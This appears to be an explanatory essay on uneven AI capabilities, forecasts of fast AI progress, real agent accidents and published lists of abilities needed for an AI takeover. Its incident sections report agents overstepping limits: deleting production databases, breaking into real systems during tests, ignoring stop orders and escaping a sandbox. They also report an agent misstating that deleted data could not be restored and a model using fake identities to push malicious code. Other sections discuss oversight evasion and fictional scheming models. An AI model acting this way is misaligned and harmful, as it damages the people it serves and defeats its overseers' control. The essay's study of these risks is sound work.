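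Aschenbrenner reached this date by extending two trends. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year. Better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computing, added roughly another threefold a year. Together, these multiplied "effective compute" by about ten each year. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was somewhat higher, a factor of 100,000, with a range from 1,000 to a million. An increase of about that size had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, so he expected another jump of the same size.

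Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 was "somewhat uneven", but he thought that it already had most of the necessary intelligence and that obvious handicaps kept it from applying that intelligence. GPT-4 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and usually answered without working through the problem first, which would make most people bad at mathematics too. He compared it to a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier and hadn't read any of the company's documents. He expected companies to fix these handicaps, a process he called "unhobbling", and produce a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a firm and work alone for weeks. He cited METR's tests as evidence. The basic version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks, and further training, tools and better supporting software raised this to nearly 40% without a new underlying model.

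Anthropic's shop experiment later gave this explanation some support. The business did much better once the agent had better tools, although the agent was also running on newer models by then. But a lack of tools doesn't easily explain why the agent still believed an employee's story about a new chief executive.

Toner calls Aschenbrenner's chart of this progress the clearest example of someone expecting jaggedness to go away. A school grade describes a child fairly well because a child's abilities grow more or less together. It doesn't describe a model that answers PhD-level questions but has trouble counting how many times two lines cross. Toner guessed that her three-year-old could count the crossings within a year but would still be nowhere near answering PhD-level questions.

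### Why automating one field might be enough

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI at first only needs to automate AI research, which people can do entirely on computers. The automated researchers can then work on whatever is left, such as robotics and laboratory biology, which skeptics often say AI will not master soon. He considered AI research fairly straightforward: read the literature, think of an idea, run an experiment, interpret the result and start again. He expected companies to run the equivalent of about 100 million automated researchers, which could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He expected the resulting superintelligence to solve robotics soon afterward.

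For AI to remove its own weaknesses quickly by automating AI research, it has to be good at nearly all of that research, including the parts it currently does badly. Any part left to people limits how much faster the work can go. If AI did 70% of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their usual speed, the project would finish about 3.3 times as fast (1 / 0.3). If AI did 90% instantly, the project would finish ten times as fast, and further improving AI at that 90% would not raise the figure.

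Aschenbrenner acknowledged this problem, accepting that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate. His best guess was that this would delay progress by only a couple of years, with research speeding up tenfold by 2028 and superintelligence arriving by the end of the decade. He thought the shortage of computing power for experiments was a bigger obstacle, because it might leave millions of automated researchers waiting for results. But he thought they could still get at least ten times as much out of each experiment by avoiding bugs and predicting which experiments were worth running.

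He thought that perhaps the most compelling objection came from a friend, James Bradbury. If more research effort speeds up progress so much, Bradbury asked, why don't the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute more to the leading companies' progress?

### Closing the gaps in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a similar story month by month in *AI 2027*, with more attention to uneven skills. Their fictional company, OpenBrain, releases a model called Agent-1 in early 2026. Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and solves well-specified programming problems very quickly, but it is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has never played. *AI 2027* compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

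By March 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-3, which programs better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Yet overall progress in algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. One reason is that Agent-3 is poor at "research taste", which means choosing the questions and experiments worth pursuing. This is hard to train because it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was good, and there are few examples to learn from.

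OpenBrain then uses its strength in programming to fix this weakness. Agent-3 quickly builds new training exercises. In one kind, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. The company also lets the model spend a long time on a problem, then trains it to reach the same answer quickly, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. This had worked for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In the scenario, it starts working for many other tasks because the models can now judge subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough.

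By August 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that matches the best people at all the mental work of AI research. By December, it has one that is much better than the best person at every mental task. The authors called this pace roughly their median guess once AI could program at that level, and thought events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower.

The scenario depends on the models becoming good at judging work, but it gives little reason to expect this by a particular date. A grader that rewards impressive research might also teach the models to look impressive, the habit Greenblatt complained of in Claude. *AI 2027* applies this worry to honesty, describing models that remain untrustworthy even as the gaps in their abilities close. Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined problems but still tells people what they want to hear on questions that nobody can check. Its successor,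 Agent-4, is more capable and knowingly works against the company.

If this forecast is right, we can learn little from today's blunders about the systems that could take over. In its scenario, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public in July 2027, skeptics are still listing what it can't do. By then the company has a better model in-house and is five months from superintelligence.

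### What the forecasters said in 2026

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the single most likely one when it was published, and its authors' median dates were somewhat later, as they have since explained, though people often misread the title as a firm prediction. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, now regularly publishes revisions, mainly to its estimate of when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

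Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported slightly earlier dates again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. On November 10 it published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

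These revisions support the view that AI progress is fast, but they are weaker evidence that unevenness is about to end, because programming is already one of AI's strongest skills. But in August the forecasters also updated their model to reflect that a company must train an AI with a new algorithm before benefiting from it, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. For the same reason, a discovery that would fix one of AI's weaknesses has no effect until a company trains an AI with it.

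Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expects unevenness to last into the critical period. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. He thinks AI could then take anywhere from under one year to over ten, with a median of four, to become obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. One reason it could take longer is that AIs have such "spiky" skills. Genius requires many skills together, and AIs might be massively superhuman in some respects but still forget the problem they were working on.

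Alexander also thinks AI's intelligence is rising faster than its "floor for common sense", by which he means the stupidest mistake it ever makes. He thinks the most likely future is one where AIs match top human researchers at AI safety work in the early 2030s, but only on average, because they are much better at some parts of the work and much worse at others. The speed of self-improvement is one of his biggest uncertainties, since it could accelerate dramatically or fizzle out for lack of computing power.

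### Why the gaps might last

Toner expects AI to keep improving but argues that several ordinary features of work could keep it uneven. One is that some tasks are hard to score. Companies have made models very good at mathematics and programming by rewarding them for correct answers, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was right. Another of her examples is planning a child's summer. Parents have to compare camps of different lengths, read reviews, check which camps are accredited and find out where the child's friends are going. This doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to turn into a score that a model could train on. *AI 2027* gets past this obstacle by supposing that models learn to judge such work themselves.

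A job can also depend on knowledge that is hard to put into text. Toner contrasts a programmer, who can paste a whole codebase into a model's input, with a colleague at Georgetown University who manages research grants. The colleague uses several awkward online systems, knows which official instructions are out of date, and keeps on good terms with the people who can approve an exception. Aschenbrenner expected AI to learn a job as a new employee does, by reading the company's documents and messages, but some of Georgetown's documents are wrong, and the colleague has to know whom to ask. An AI could learn this too, but Toner suspects that anyone who built one for Georgetown would have to redo much of the work for the next university.

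In some settings, people want the AI to fail. Scientists have no reason to trick a model they use for their own research, but a shop's customers might, and a military opponent certainly would. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that an AI agent reads, a method called prompt injection. Toner says models are getting harder to fool in such ways, but determined people still manage it. *AI 2027* assumes that this gap closes early. In its scenario, the model OpenBrain releases in July 2027 is extremely hard to talk out of its rules. The gap matters especially for a takeover, because an AI would face millions of opponents as soon as people realized what it was doing.

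Physical work is the remaining obstacle on Toner's list, and she thinks it affects many jobs that look purely mental. An event planner can do most things online but benefits from walking through the venue. Some laboratories can already mix and test new materials automatically when the ingredients are powders or liquids. But Toner's husband, a chemist, does research that involves building a part, finding out why it doesn't quite work and building another. A senior scientist could draw on decades of hands-on experience to advise him over a video call, but Toner has a hard time imagining an AI without such experience doing as well.

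### Could AI learn these things without real-world practice?

Much of the disagreement is about whether skill at tasks that are easy to practice carries over to other tasks. Cotra debated this with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organizations, which takes time, and that people may not want to be exposed to its mistakes while it learns. He also thought that new models trained to reason step by step were making AI more uneven, because they had improved most at questions with clear right answers.

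Cotra thought the gaps might close all at once. She thought AI was unreliable mainly because it was still worse than people at a couple of underlying skills, such as noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples. If companies brought those skills up to human level, they might not have to make AI reliable one job at a time. She imagined that after 10 million rounds of practice on video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. She thought companies had a strong motive to try this because they want to build a truly general AI.

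Cotra and Narayanan agreed fairly well on what evidence would settle whether the gaps will close. Narayanan said he would be most convinced if someone developed an AI's real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, entirely or mostly in a laboratory. He would also change his mind considerably if a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights worked well enough in 2025 or 2026 that people wanted to use it. Companies' success with mathematics doesn't answer the question, since both sides expected AI to do well where it can easily practice and check the result.

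Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind are closer to Toner's view. They expect jaggedness in AI models to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. They suggest watching for two unusual strengths that could trigger this self-teaching. One is skill at programming and other parts of AI research, as in *AI 2027*. The other is skill at learning how to acquire new abilities, which resembles what Cotra had in mind.

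By their definition, though, AI could remain jagged even after surpassing people at everything. Toner makes the stronger claim that AI may remain bad at important things.

### The order of arrival

Even if AI eventually surpasses people at everything, Toner thinks it matters a lot which abilities come first and how long the others take. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates. The temperature evens out in the end, but until then the fluid forms swirls and patches that are much hotter or colder than the average. People will live through the transition, and what happens to them early on affects who has power and who makes later decisions about AI.

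The forecasts differ over the drop-in remote worker. Aschenbrenner thought that fitting imperfect AI into a company would take so much effort that better AI might arrive before most companies had finished. They could then skip that work and use the new system instead. Toner doubts that such a worker will appear before AI has transformed everything else. In the meantime, she expects the companies that change their procedures to suit uneven AI to do best, which favors new firms over established ones.

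She also thinks "centaurs", teams in which people and AI cover each other's weak spots, may stay important for quite a long time. Many people could keep their positions of authority while relying more and more on advice from AI. Narayanan similarly expects jobs to shift towards whatever AI can't yet do. He thinks what it means to run a company will keep changing as everyone adopts the same tools, so he doesn't expect AI to suddenly become superhuman at it.

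AI could be very disruptive under either forecast. Toner says it could be so in the short run, and could be better than people at most or all things in the long run. Morris and colleagues think that highly uneven systems could transform society long before any AI matches people across the board. The main dispute is about the years between the short run and the long run.

### What each forecast implies for a takeover

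If the gaps close quickly, Bostrom's scenario is delayed but otherwise much as he described it. Today's clumsy systems would be an early version of his seed AI, and their weaknesses would offer protection only until AI could do its own research. The public might not see that change. In *AI 2027*, the decisive improvements happen inside one company, so people who judge AI by the products they can buy are months behind. Work on safeguards that take years to build would have to start while AI still looked unimpressive.

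According to Axios' *First look* (2026), six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040 to gain that time. They proposed doing this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

If the gaps last, an AI would depend on people for longer, and people would have more time to discover what it can do. Toner thinks this is probably a good sign for AI control, which means using some AI systems to monitor and restrain others that people can't fully trust. But abilities could develop in an unlucky order. AI might become excellent at hacking well before it is much use for defense, or very persuasive while it is still poor at safety research. Toner therefore wants people to work hard now on applying AI to safety research and to defense against cyberattacks and biological weapons,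 so that these might become some of its strengths. Someone who expects all skills to improve together has more reason to wait for better AI.

Alexander sees a particular danger in the order in which AI gains abilities. Safety research might be unusually hard for AI because it involves philosophical questions with little training data and no clear way to score the answers. But companies are already training AI to do machine-learning research, and some of that skill should carry over to safety research. He also thinks the easiest way for AI to become unstoppable would be through superhuman persuasion, which it might develop before it was generally superintelligent.

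Toner's centaurs could make an AI takeover harder or easier. People who check an AI's plans and do the tasks it can't are well placed to notice something wrong. But they also supply the abilities the AI lacks, and if they have come to trust its advice, they may do so without asking what the plan is for.

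## The view that unreliable agents are dangerous in themselves

An AI agent that isn't seeking power can still do serious damage. Poor judgment might make an AI worse at plotting a takeover, but it also makes a capable AI more dangerous in ordinary use. Companies now give agents access to databases, email accounts and computer networks, and an agent that misreads a situation can destroy months of work before anyone notices.

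### The Golem problem

Morris and colleagues call one form of this danger the "Golem Problem". In Jewish folklore, a golem is a powerful clay servant that carries out orders without understanding them. An AI resembles one if it is superhuman in a narrow field, such as programming or scientific reasoning, but lacks the common sense to operate safely. Such an AI may pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences.

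The same researchers argued that a very jagged AI is less likely to escape human control, because it still needs people to do what it can't. But the same weakness that keeps an AI from managing a plan across several fields may also keep it from seeing how an action in one field affects another. Whether people are safer with such an AI depends on how closely they supervise it. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see a model's greatest strengths may overestimate its weakest abilities and trust it too much. For example, people may give more freedom to an agent that programs brilliantly but sometimes confuses a test with a real situation than to a mediocre one that makes the same mistake.

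### The "hot mess" theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the failures of very capable AI will mostly be of this kind. He pointed out that the classic takeover story assumes a superintelligent AI will also be "supercoherent", meaning that it pursues a consistent goal far more single-mindedly than any person or institution does. He suggested instead that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. An AI that pursues no consistent goal would pose risks more like industrial accidents or misinformation than like a plot against humanity.

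He tested this with an informal survey of 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which Sohl-Dickstein described as how well a single fixed set of goals explains the entity's behavior. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, entities with higher average rankings for intelligence had lower average rankings for coherence.

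Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several of its weaknesses. The group was small and its members had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been judging the same thing. People may also see a clever creature's behavior as incoherent because they don't understand its plans.

Critics added that a simple thing can seem coherent because it does so little. An oak tree, for example, rarely does anything that conflicts with its survival, but it couldn't learn to pull a lever for water. The pattern among organizations might also result from how they were chosen. If an organization can become well known by being either intelligent or consistent, a list of well-known ones will include few that are neither, so the two qualities will look opposed even if they are unrelated.

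Even if the pattern is real, incoherent AI may not be safe. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls by half, the entity becomes five times as effective. In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader argued that the reassuring conclusion depends on the premise that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently. People are a counterexample, because they have driven many simpler species to extinction even though the survey ranked smarter creatures as less coherent.

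The survey is therefore better evidence of how a few scientists use the word "coherent" than of how future AI will behave. Researchers at Anthropic have since measured incoherence in AI models directly. Real incidents also provide evidence of what agents do when they fail outside an experiment.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could change the live database as well as the application's code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should be changed, but the agent deleted the live database. According to SFist (2025), it wrote that it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

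It also gave him false information about the damage. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said it was impossible to restore an earlier version, but that the restore worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still save. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was introducing automatic separation of live and development databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the live program.

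A similar mistake did more harm nine months later at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. When it had trouble with a login credential, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

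Nobody had given the agent permission to do this. In an unrelated file, it found an access key that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. Crane says the company didn't know the key could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds. It also destroyed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, hadn't checked, and had broken a rule against destructive actions the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession. An AI's account of its own reasons, written afterwards, is not reliable evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the order of events.

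The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails, with only a three-month-old backup to work from. Railway later recovered the whole database. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explained that the company's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent had used an older interface that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

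Newer models still make mistakes like this. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) describes the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

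It is hard to say how common such accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells security products, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. That count can't give a rate without knowing how often agents did the same kind of work safely.

### Real attacks that began as exercises

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed more alarming mistakes. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how versions of Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

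Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and it continued the attack each time. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack if the model was connected to the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the public registry's security systems removed it. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

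The models' safety training didn't prevent any of this, and Anthropic had switched off the extra safeguards it puts on its public products. No one noticed the incidents until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first review had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

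Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be less likely to surprise people than a hidden goal, because incoherence would be obvious at every stage of an AI's development. But in these cases, the evidence was in the logs for weeks or months before anyone looked for it.

### Accident and recklessness

Anthropic saw no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But it was judging its own product, and it conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of good behavior, so "accident" doesn't fully describe some of what happened.

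An accident, strictly speaking, is harm that the agent had no good reason to expect. Recklessness is acting deliberately on a bad estimate of the risk. The PocketOS agent meant to delete a storage volume and assumed without checking that this would affect only test data. Mythos 5 was more clearly reckless because it identified the exact circumstance that would make its action wrong, then dismissed that possibility on poor evidence.

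Better information, such as a clear warning that a database is live, would prevent many accidents. But a reckless agent may already have the information it needs, so developers have to make it more cautious when it is unsure or prevent it from acting alone. An AI that misjudges risks this badly might also misjudge its chances of taking power and try too early.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test where the internet connection was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it did so in nine of 43 runs by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and that the actions affected real people and organizations. One of these actions is hard to explain as an accident. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the model created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve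 malicious code.

The AI researcher David Krueger goes further and sees AIs turning against people. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) describes how an agent used by Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored repeated orders to stop until she forcibly shut it down. Ignoring such orders makes an agent much more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the agent had an aim opposed to hers. Nothing in Krueger's account suggests that it tried to prevent the shutdown.

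### How accidents could reach catastrophic scale

Losing a database can ruin a small business, but it is far from a threat to humanity. Wider use of agents would make such accidents more frequent, but not necessarily larger. If they happen independently of one another, society can absorb them much as it absorbs car crashes.

The danger is greater if many systems fail together. Suppose ten power companies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shutdown on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all ten shut down on the same day is one in 10^30. If all ten rely on copies of the same agent, which could all make the same mistake in an unusual situation, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. AI models' errors tend to overlap, especially among models from the same developer.

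A wave of outages in November 2026 showed how AI can contribute to widespread failures without directly causing them. AI models had found so many security flaws in software that organizations were rushing to repair them. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched repairs to outages at banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to the repairs. One software executive told Forlini that an AI can find a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break.

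In January, Morris and colleagues warned that a sudden improvement in AI's ability to find software flaws could endanger banks and power grids before defenses caught up. In November, some of the damage came from the rush to build those defenses. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who said organizations were installing more repairs at once than their systems could handle. This resembles the Golem problem, although people were installing the repairs.

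An AI in charge of a critical system might cause a catastrophe even if no other system fails. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply an engineering method for safety-critical systems that treats an accident as a failure to keep a process within safe limits. This can happen even if every component works as designed. An AI could likewise behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard through its interaction with people and other machines. Barrett and colleagues mention nuclear command, power grids and financial systems as areas where losing control could lead to catastrophe.

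An accident could reach catastrophic scale if people gave agents control over irreversible actions, such as launching nuclear missiles, or if many essential services failed faster than people could repair them. None of the agent accidents described here came close to either. Such a disaster could kill a great many people, but it wouldn't be a takeover, since no AI would have to end up in control.

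### Why accidents are easier to correct

An agent that causes harm by accident doesn't try to get around the safeguards people add afterward, as an adversary would. After Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions, a confused agent that made the same request would no longer destroy the data immediately. An AI that wanted the data gone could look for another way to delete it, wait out the delay, or keep people from noticing. If people survive an accident, they can learn from it and make the next one less likely.

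But the lessons spread slowly. Replit began separating live data from test data in July 2025, and agents using other companies' tools were still confusing the two a year later. Crane argues that written rules are only advice to an agent, so companies should build limits into the systems it uses, for instance by requiring confirmation the agent can't supply.

A capable agent can also get around a safeguard without any hostile aim. According to TechTarget, the OpenAI models that broke into another company, Hugging Face, were looking for the answers to a test. They escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw. To contain such an agent, developers need defenses nearly as strong as they would need against an adversary, even if the agent doesn't try to cover its tracks.

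## Which abilities a takeover would need

A deliberate takeover would require skill, unlike deleting a database, which an AI agent can do without being especially good at anything. How much people should worry about an uneven AI depends on which skills a takeover requires. Researchers and campaigners have published several lists of these skills since 2014. They disagree about which skills to include and how good the AI would have to be at them, and they haven't settled whether it would need all of them or only one or two.

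A capability bundle is a set of abilities that would be enough for a takeover if an AI had all of them at once. Requirements are conjunctive if the AI needs every ability on a list, and disjunctive if any one of several would be enough.

### Four published lists

*Superintelligence 8* lists six abilities that Bostrom thought would be useful to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. He calls them cognitive superpowers. Intelligence amplification lets the AI improve its own mind. Strategizing helps it reach distant goals and overcome opposition, while social manipulation wins it support and helps it escape human control. Hacking brings in money and hardware. Technology research could give it weapons and surveillance tools, and economic productivity would pay for the rest.

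The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, started from an argument about motive. Power is useful for almost any goal, but an AI will seek it for that reason only if it makes plans and understands what power would do for it. People then need to worry only if the AI is also very good at something that matters. This gives three properties, and his argument concerns systems that have all of them:

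- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or political strategy.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model covers the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Roughly, the AI can work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off about as well as a person can.

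A system can have one of these abilities without the others. The Go program AlphaGo plans its moves, but it models only the game. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't a planner in Carlsmith's sense unless it uses the plan to pursue an objective. An uneven AI could still qualify, because he does not require human-level AI or superintelligence and allows many smaller systems working together to count as one.

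The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of published research guided by more than 100 experts, discusses "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. It lists seven relevant abilities: acting autonomously toward goals, deception, inferring what people believe and intend, situational awareness (such as knowing when people are testing it), evading oversight, persuasion, and keeping copies of itself running. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the list as incomplete and don't specify how much of each ability an AI would need. They write that experts disagree about which combination is necessary, but that an AI would have to use several of these abilities together over a long period. They add that it would also need a tendency to use them against people and the opportunity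 to do so.

TakeOverBench, a website launched in January 2026, links different takeover scenarios to different sets of abilities. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two organizations that campaign on AI risk, run the site. As they explain in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, they took nine dangerous capabilities from "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and many co-authors. They then wrote the scenarios themselves and decided which of the nine capabilities each would require.

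In one of these scenarios, an AI takes over by improving itself and needs only the ability to develop AI. In another, AIs in powerful positions collude, which takes long-term planning, situational awareness and political strategy. The mass persuasion scenario requires six abilities, and the weapons of mass destruction scenario requires seven. In both, the AI must be able to hack and to spread copies of itself.

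| | What the AI needs together | Level | Where the list comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 8* | Left open, since some of the six may produce the rest | Better than the rest of civilization combined | Reasoning about what would help an AI take control |
| Carlsmith | All three properties, but only some of the powerful tasks | Better than the best humans at those tasks | An argument about when AI would seek power and when that would matter |
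| Bengio and colleagues | Several of seven, with no agreement on which | None given | A review of research, with expert advice |
| TakeOverBench | Everything listed for any one of four stories | None given | A 2023 paper's abilities, matched to stories the site's makers composed |

Planning and persuasion appear in some form on all four lists. Otherwise the lists reflect different concerns. Bostrom was thinking about an AI that has to beat a whole civilization, so he included making money and inventing weapons. Most of the entries in the table by Bengio and colleagues concern misleading people and escaping their supervision, which an AI might manage without being able to defeat anyone afterward. None of the four lists has a separate entry for reliability or physical work, although Cotra and Lee both treat physical work as a major reason why AI still depends on people.

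The lists are not independent, so their overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* cites Bostrom's book, and its *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* cites Karnofsky's essay about AIs winning by sheer numbers.

### How good is good enough?

Carlsmith says his conditions lean toward being necessary for danger rather than sufficient, so some systems that meet them might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He had not heard of a good threshold that was both, and he doubted that one exists. Which abilities give an AI power can also change. Hacking, for example, may give an AI less power once defenders have AI that is just as good at finding and fixing security flaws.

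TakeOverBench goes further, stating that takeovers like the ones it describes become possible once AIs have the listed abilities. This claim that the abilities are sufficient is hard to assess without knowing what level of each is required. AI systems already do some AI development, so having that ability to some degree is clearly not enough. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* acknowledges that nobody knows exactly where the dangerous levels are and that existing tests can't always measure them.

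The planning score shows how rough these levels can be. The site measures planning by METR's time horizon, and at launch a score of 100% meant a horizon of eight hours. A commenter from METR objected that eight hours would not be enough for a takeover and said METR's "working lower bound" was 40 hours. When another reader asked about that figure, the commenter softened it to an initial guess at when people should start worrying, in particular about AIs that copy themselves and escape control.

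The commenter didn't know the exact reasoning behind the figure, but pointed out that people can't really start a viable company with plans that take only about a week of work. An AI that did something equivalent while evading detection would need advantages that made up for its many weaknesses. By January 29 the site had adopted 40 hours, so the score of a model with an eight-hour horizon would have dropped from 100% to 20% even though the model hadn't changed.

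### All of these, or any of these?

Suppose an AI's abilities reach the levels needed for a takeover at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. If a takeover requires all of them, it becomes possible when the last ability reaches its level, at max(t₁, …, tₙ). If any one of them is enough, it becomes possible when the first does, at min(t₁, …, tₙ).

The AI in the following table is invented. Each score is out of 100 and rises by 10 points a year, and 70 is good enough for every ability.

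| Ability | Score now | Years until it reaches 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90 | Reached two years ago |
| AI research | 75 | Reached six months ago |
| Long-term planning | 60 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 40 | 3 |
| Physical work | 20 | 5 |

If a takeover requires all of these abilities, this AI won't be capable of one for another five years, and its clumsiness with physical objects is good news. If any one of them is enough, it has been capable for two years. The AI's scores are the same in both cases, and more precise testing wouldn't help settle which conclusion is right.

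Most of the published proposals fall somewhere between the two. TakeOverBench requires every ability within a story, but any of its four stories is enough. The danger therefore begins when the AI first has all the abilities for any one story. If the invented AI could take over either with hacking, planning and persuasion or with planning and physical work, it would have the first set of abilities in three years and the second in five, so the danger would begin in three years. Carlsmith combines the rules in the opposite order, requiring all three properties but leaving open which powerful tasks the AI is good at.

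In the discussion of Mowshowitz's claim, the reader who thought nobody knows which rule holds also doubted that anyone has a suitable way to divide up the abilities. A takeover that seems to need all of several abilities might need only some of them, or the reverse.

The published lists divide social abilities differently. Bostrom's has a single entry for social manipulation. TakeOverBench separates persuasion from political strategy, and Bengio and colleagues separate persuasion from deception and from understanding other people's minds. An AI that could talk almost any individual into almost anything, but did not know how to hold a political coalition together, might meet the requirement on one list and fail it on another.

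Mistakes in a list can make the predicted date too early or too late. If the list omits a route to takeover, the danger may come sooner than predicted, because an extra route can only bring the date forward or leave it unchanged. It is hard to give an example of a missing route, since anyone who could describe one would add it to the list. If the list omits something that every route requires, the danger may come later. Physical work and reliability could be such requirements, and none of the four lists includes them as separate items.

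### Using one ability to gain another

It is hard to find a single ability that would clearly be enough for a takeover on its own. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that could only trade shares. One suggested that it might gather trillions of dollars, which would give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that people would never tolerate one trader winning on that scale, and would close the stock markets or make buyers come to the trading floor in person and sign on paper. To prevent this, the AI would need an ability besides trading, either to hide its gains or to win over the people who could stop it.

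But an AI might be able to use one ability to gain others, as Bostrom's seed AI does with its skill at AI research. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* extended this to the other superpowers. An AI with superhuman powers of manipulation could get human AI researchers to improve it. An AI with a lot of money might do the same with only ordinary human persuasiveness, and it could get the money through business or hacking. An AI outstanding at technology research could also earn money, if it had some basic ability to operate in the economy.

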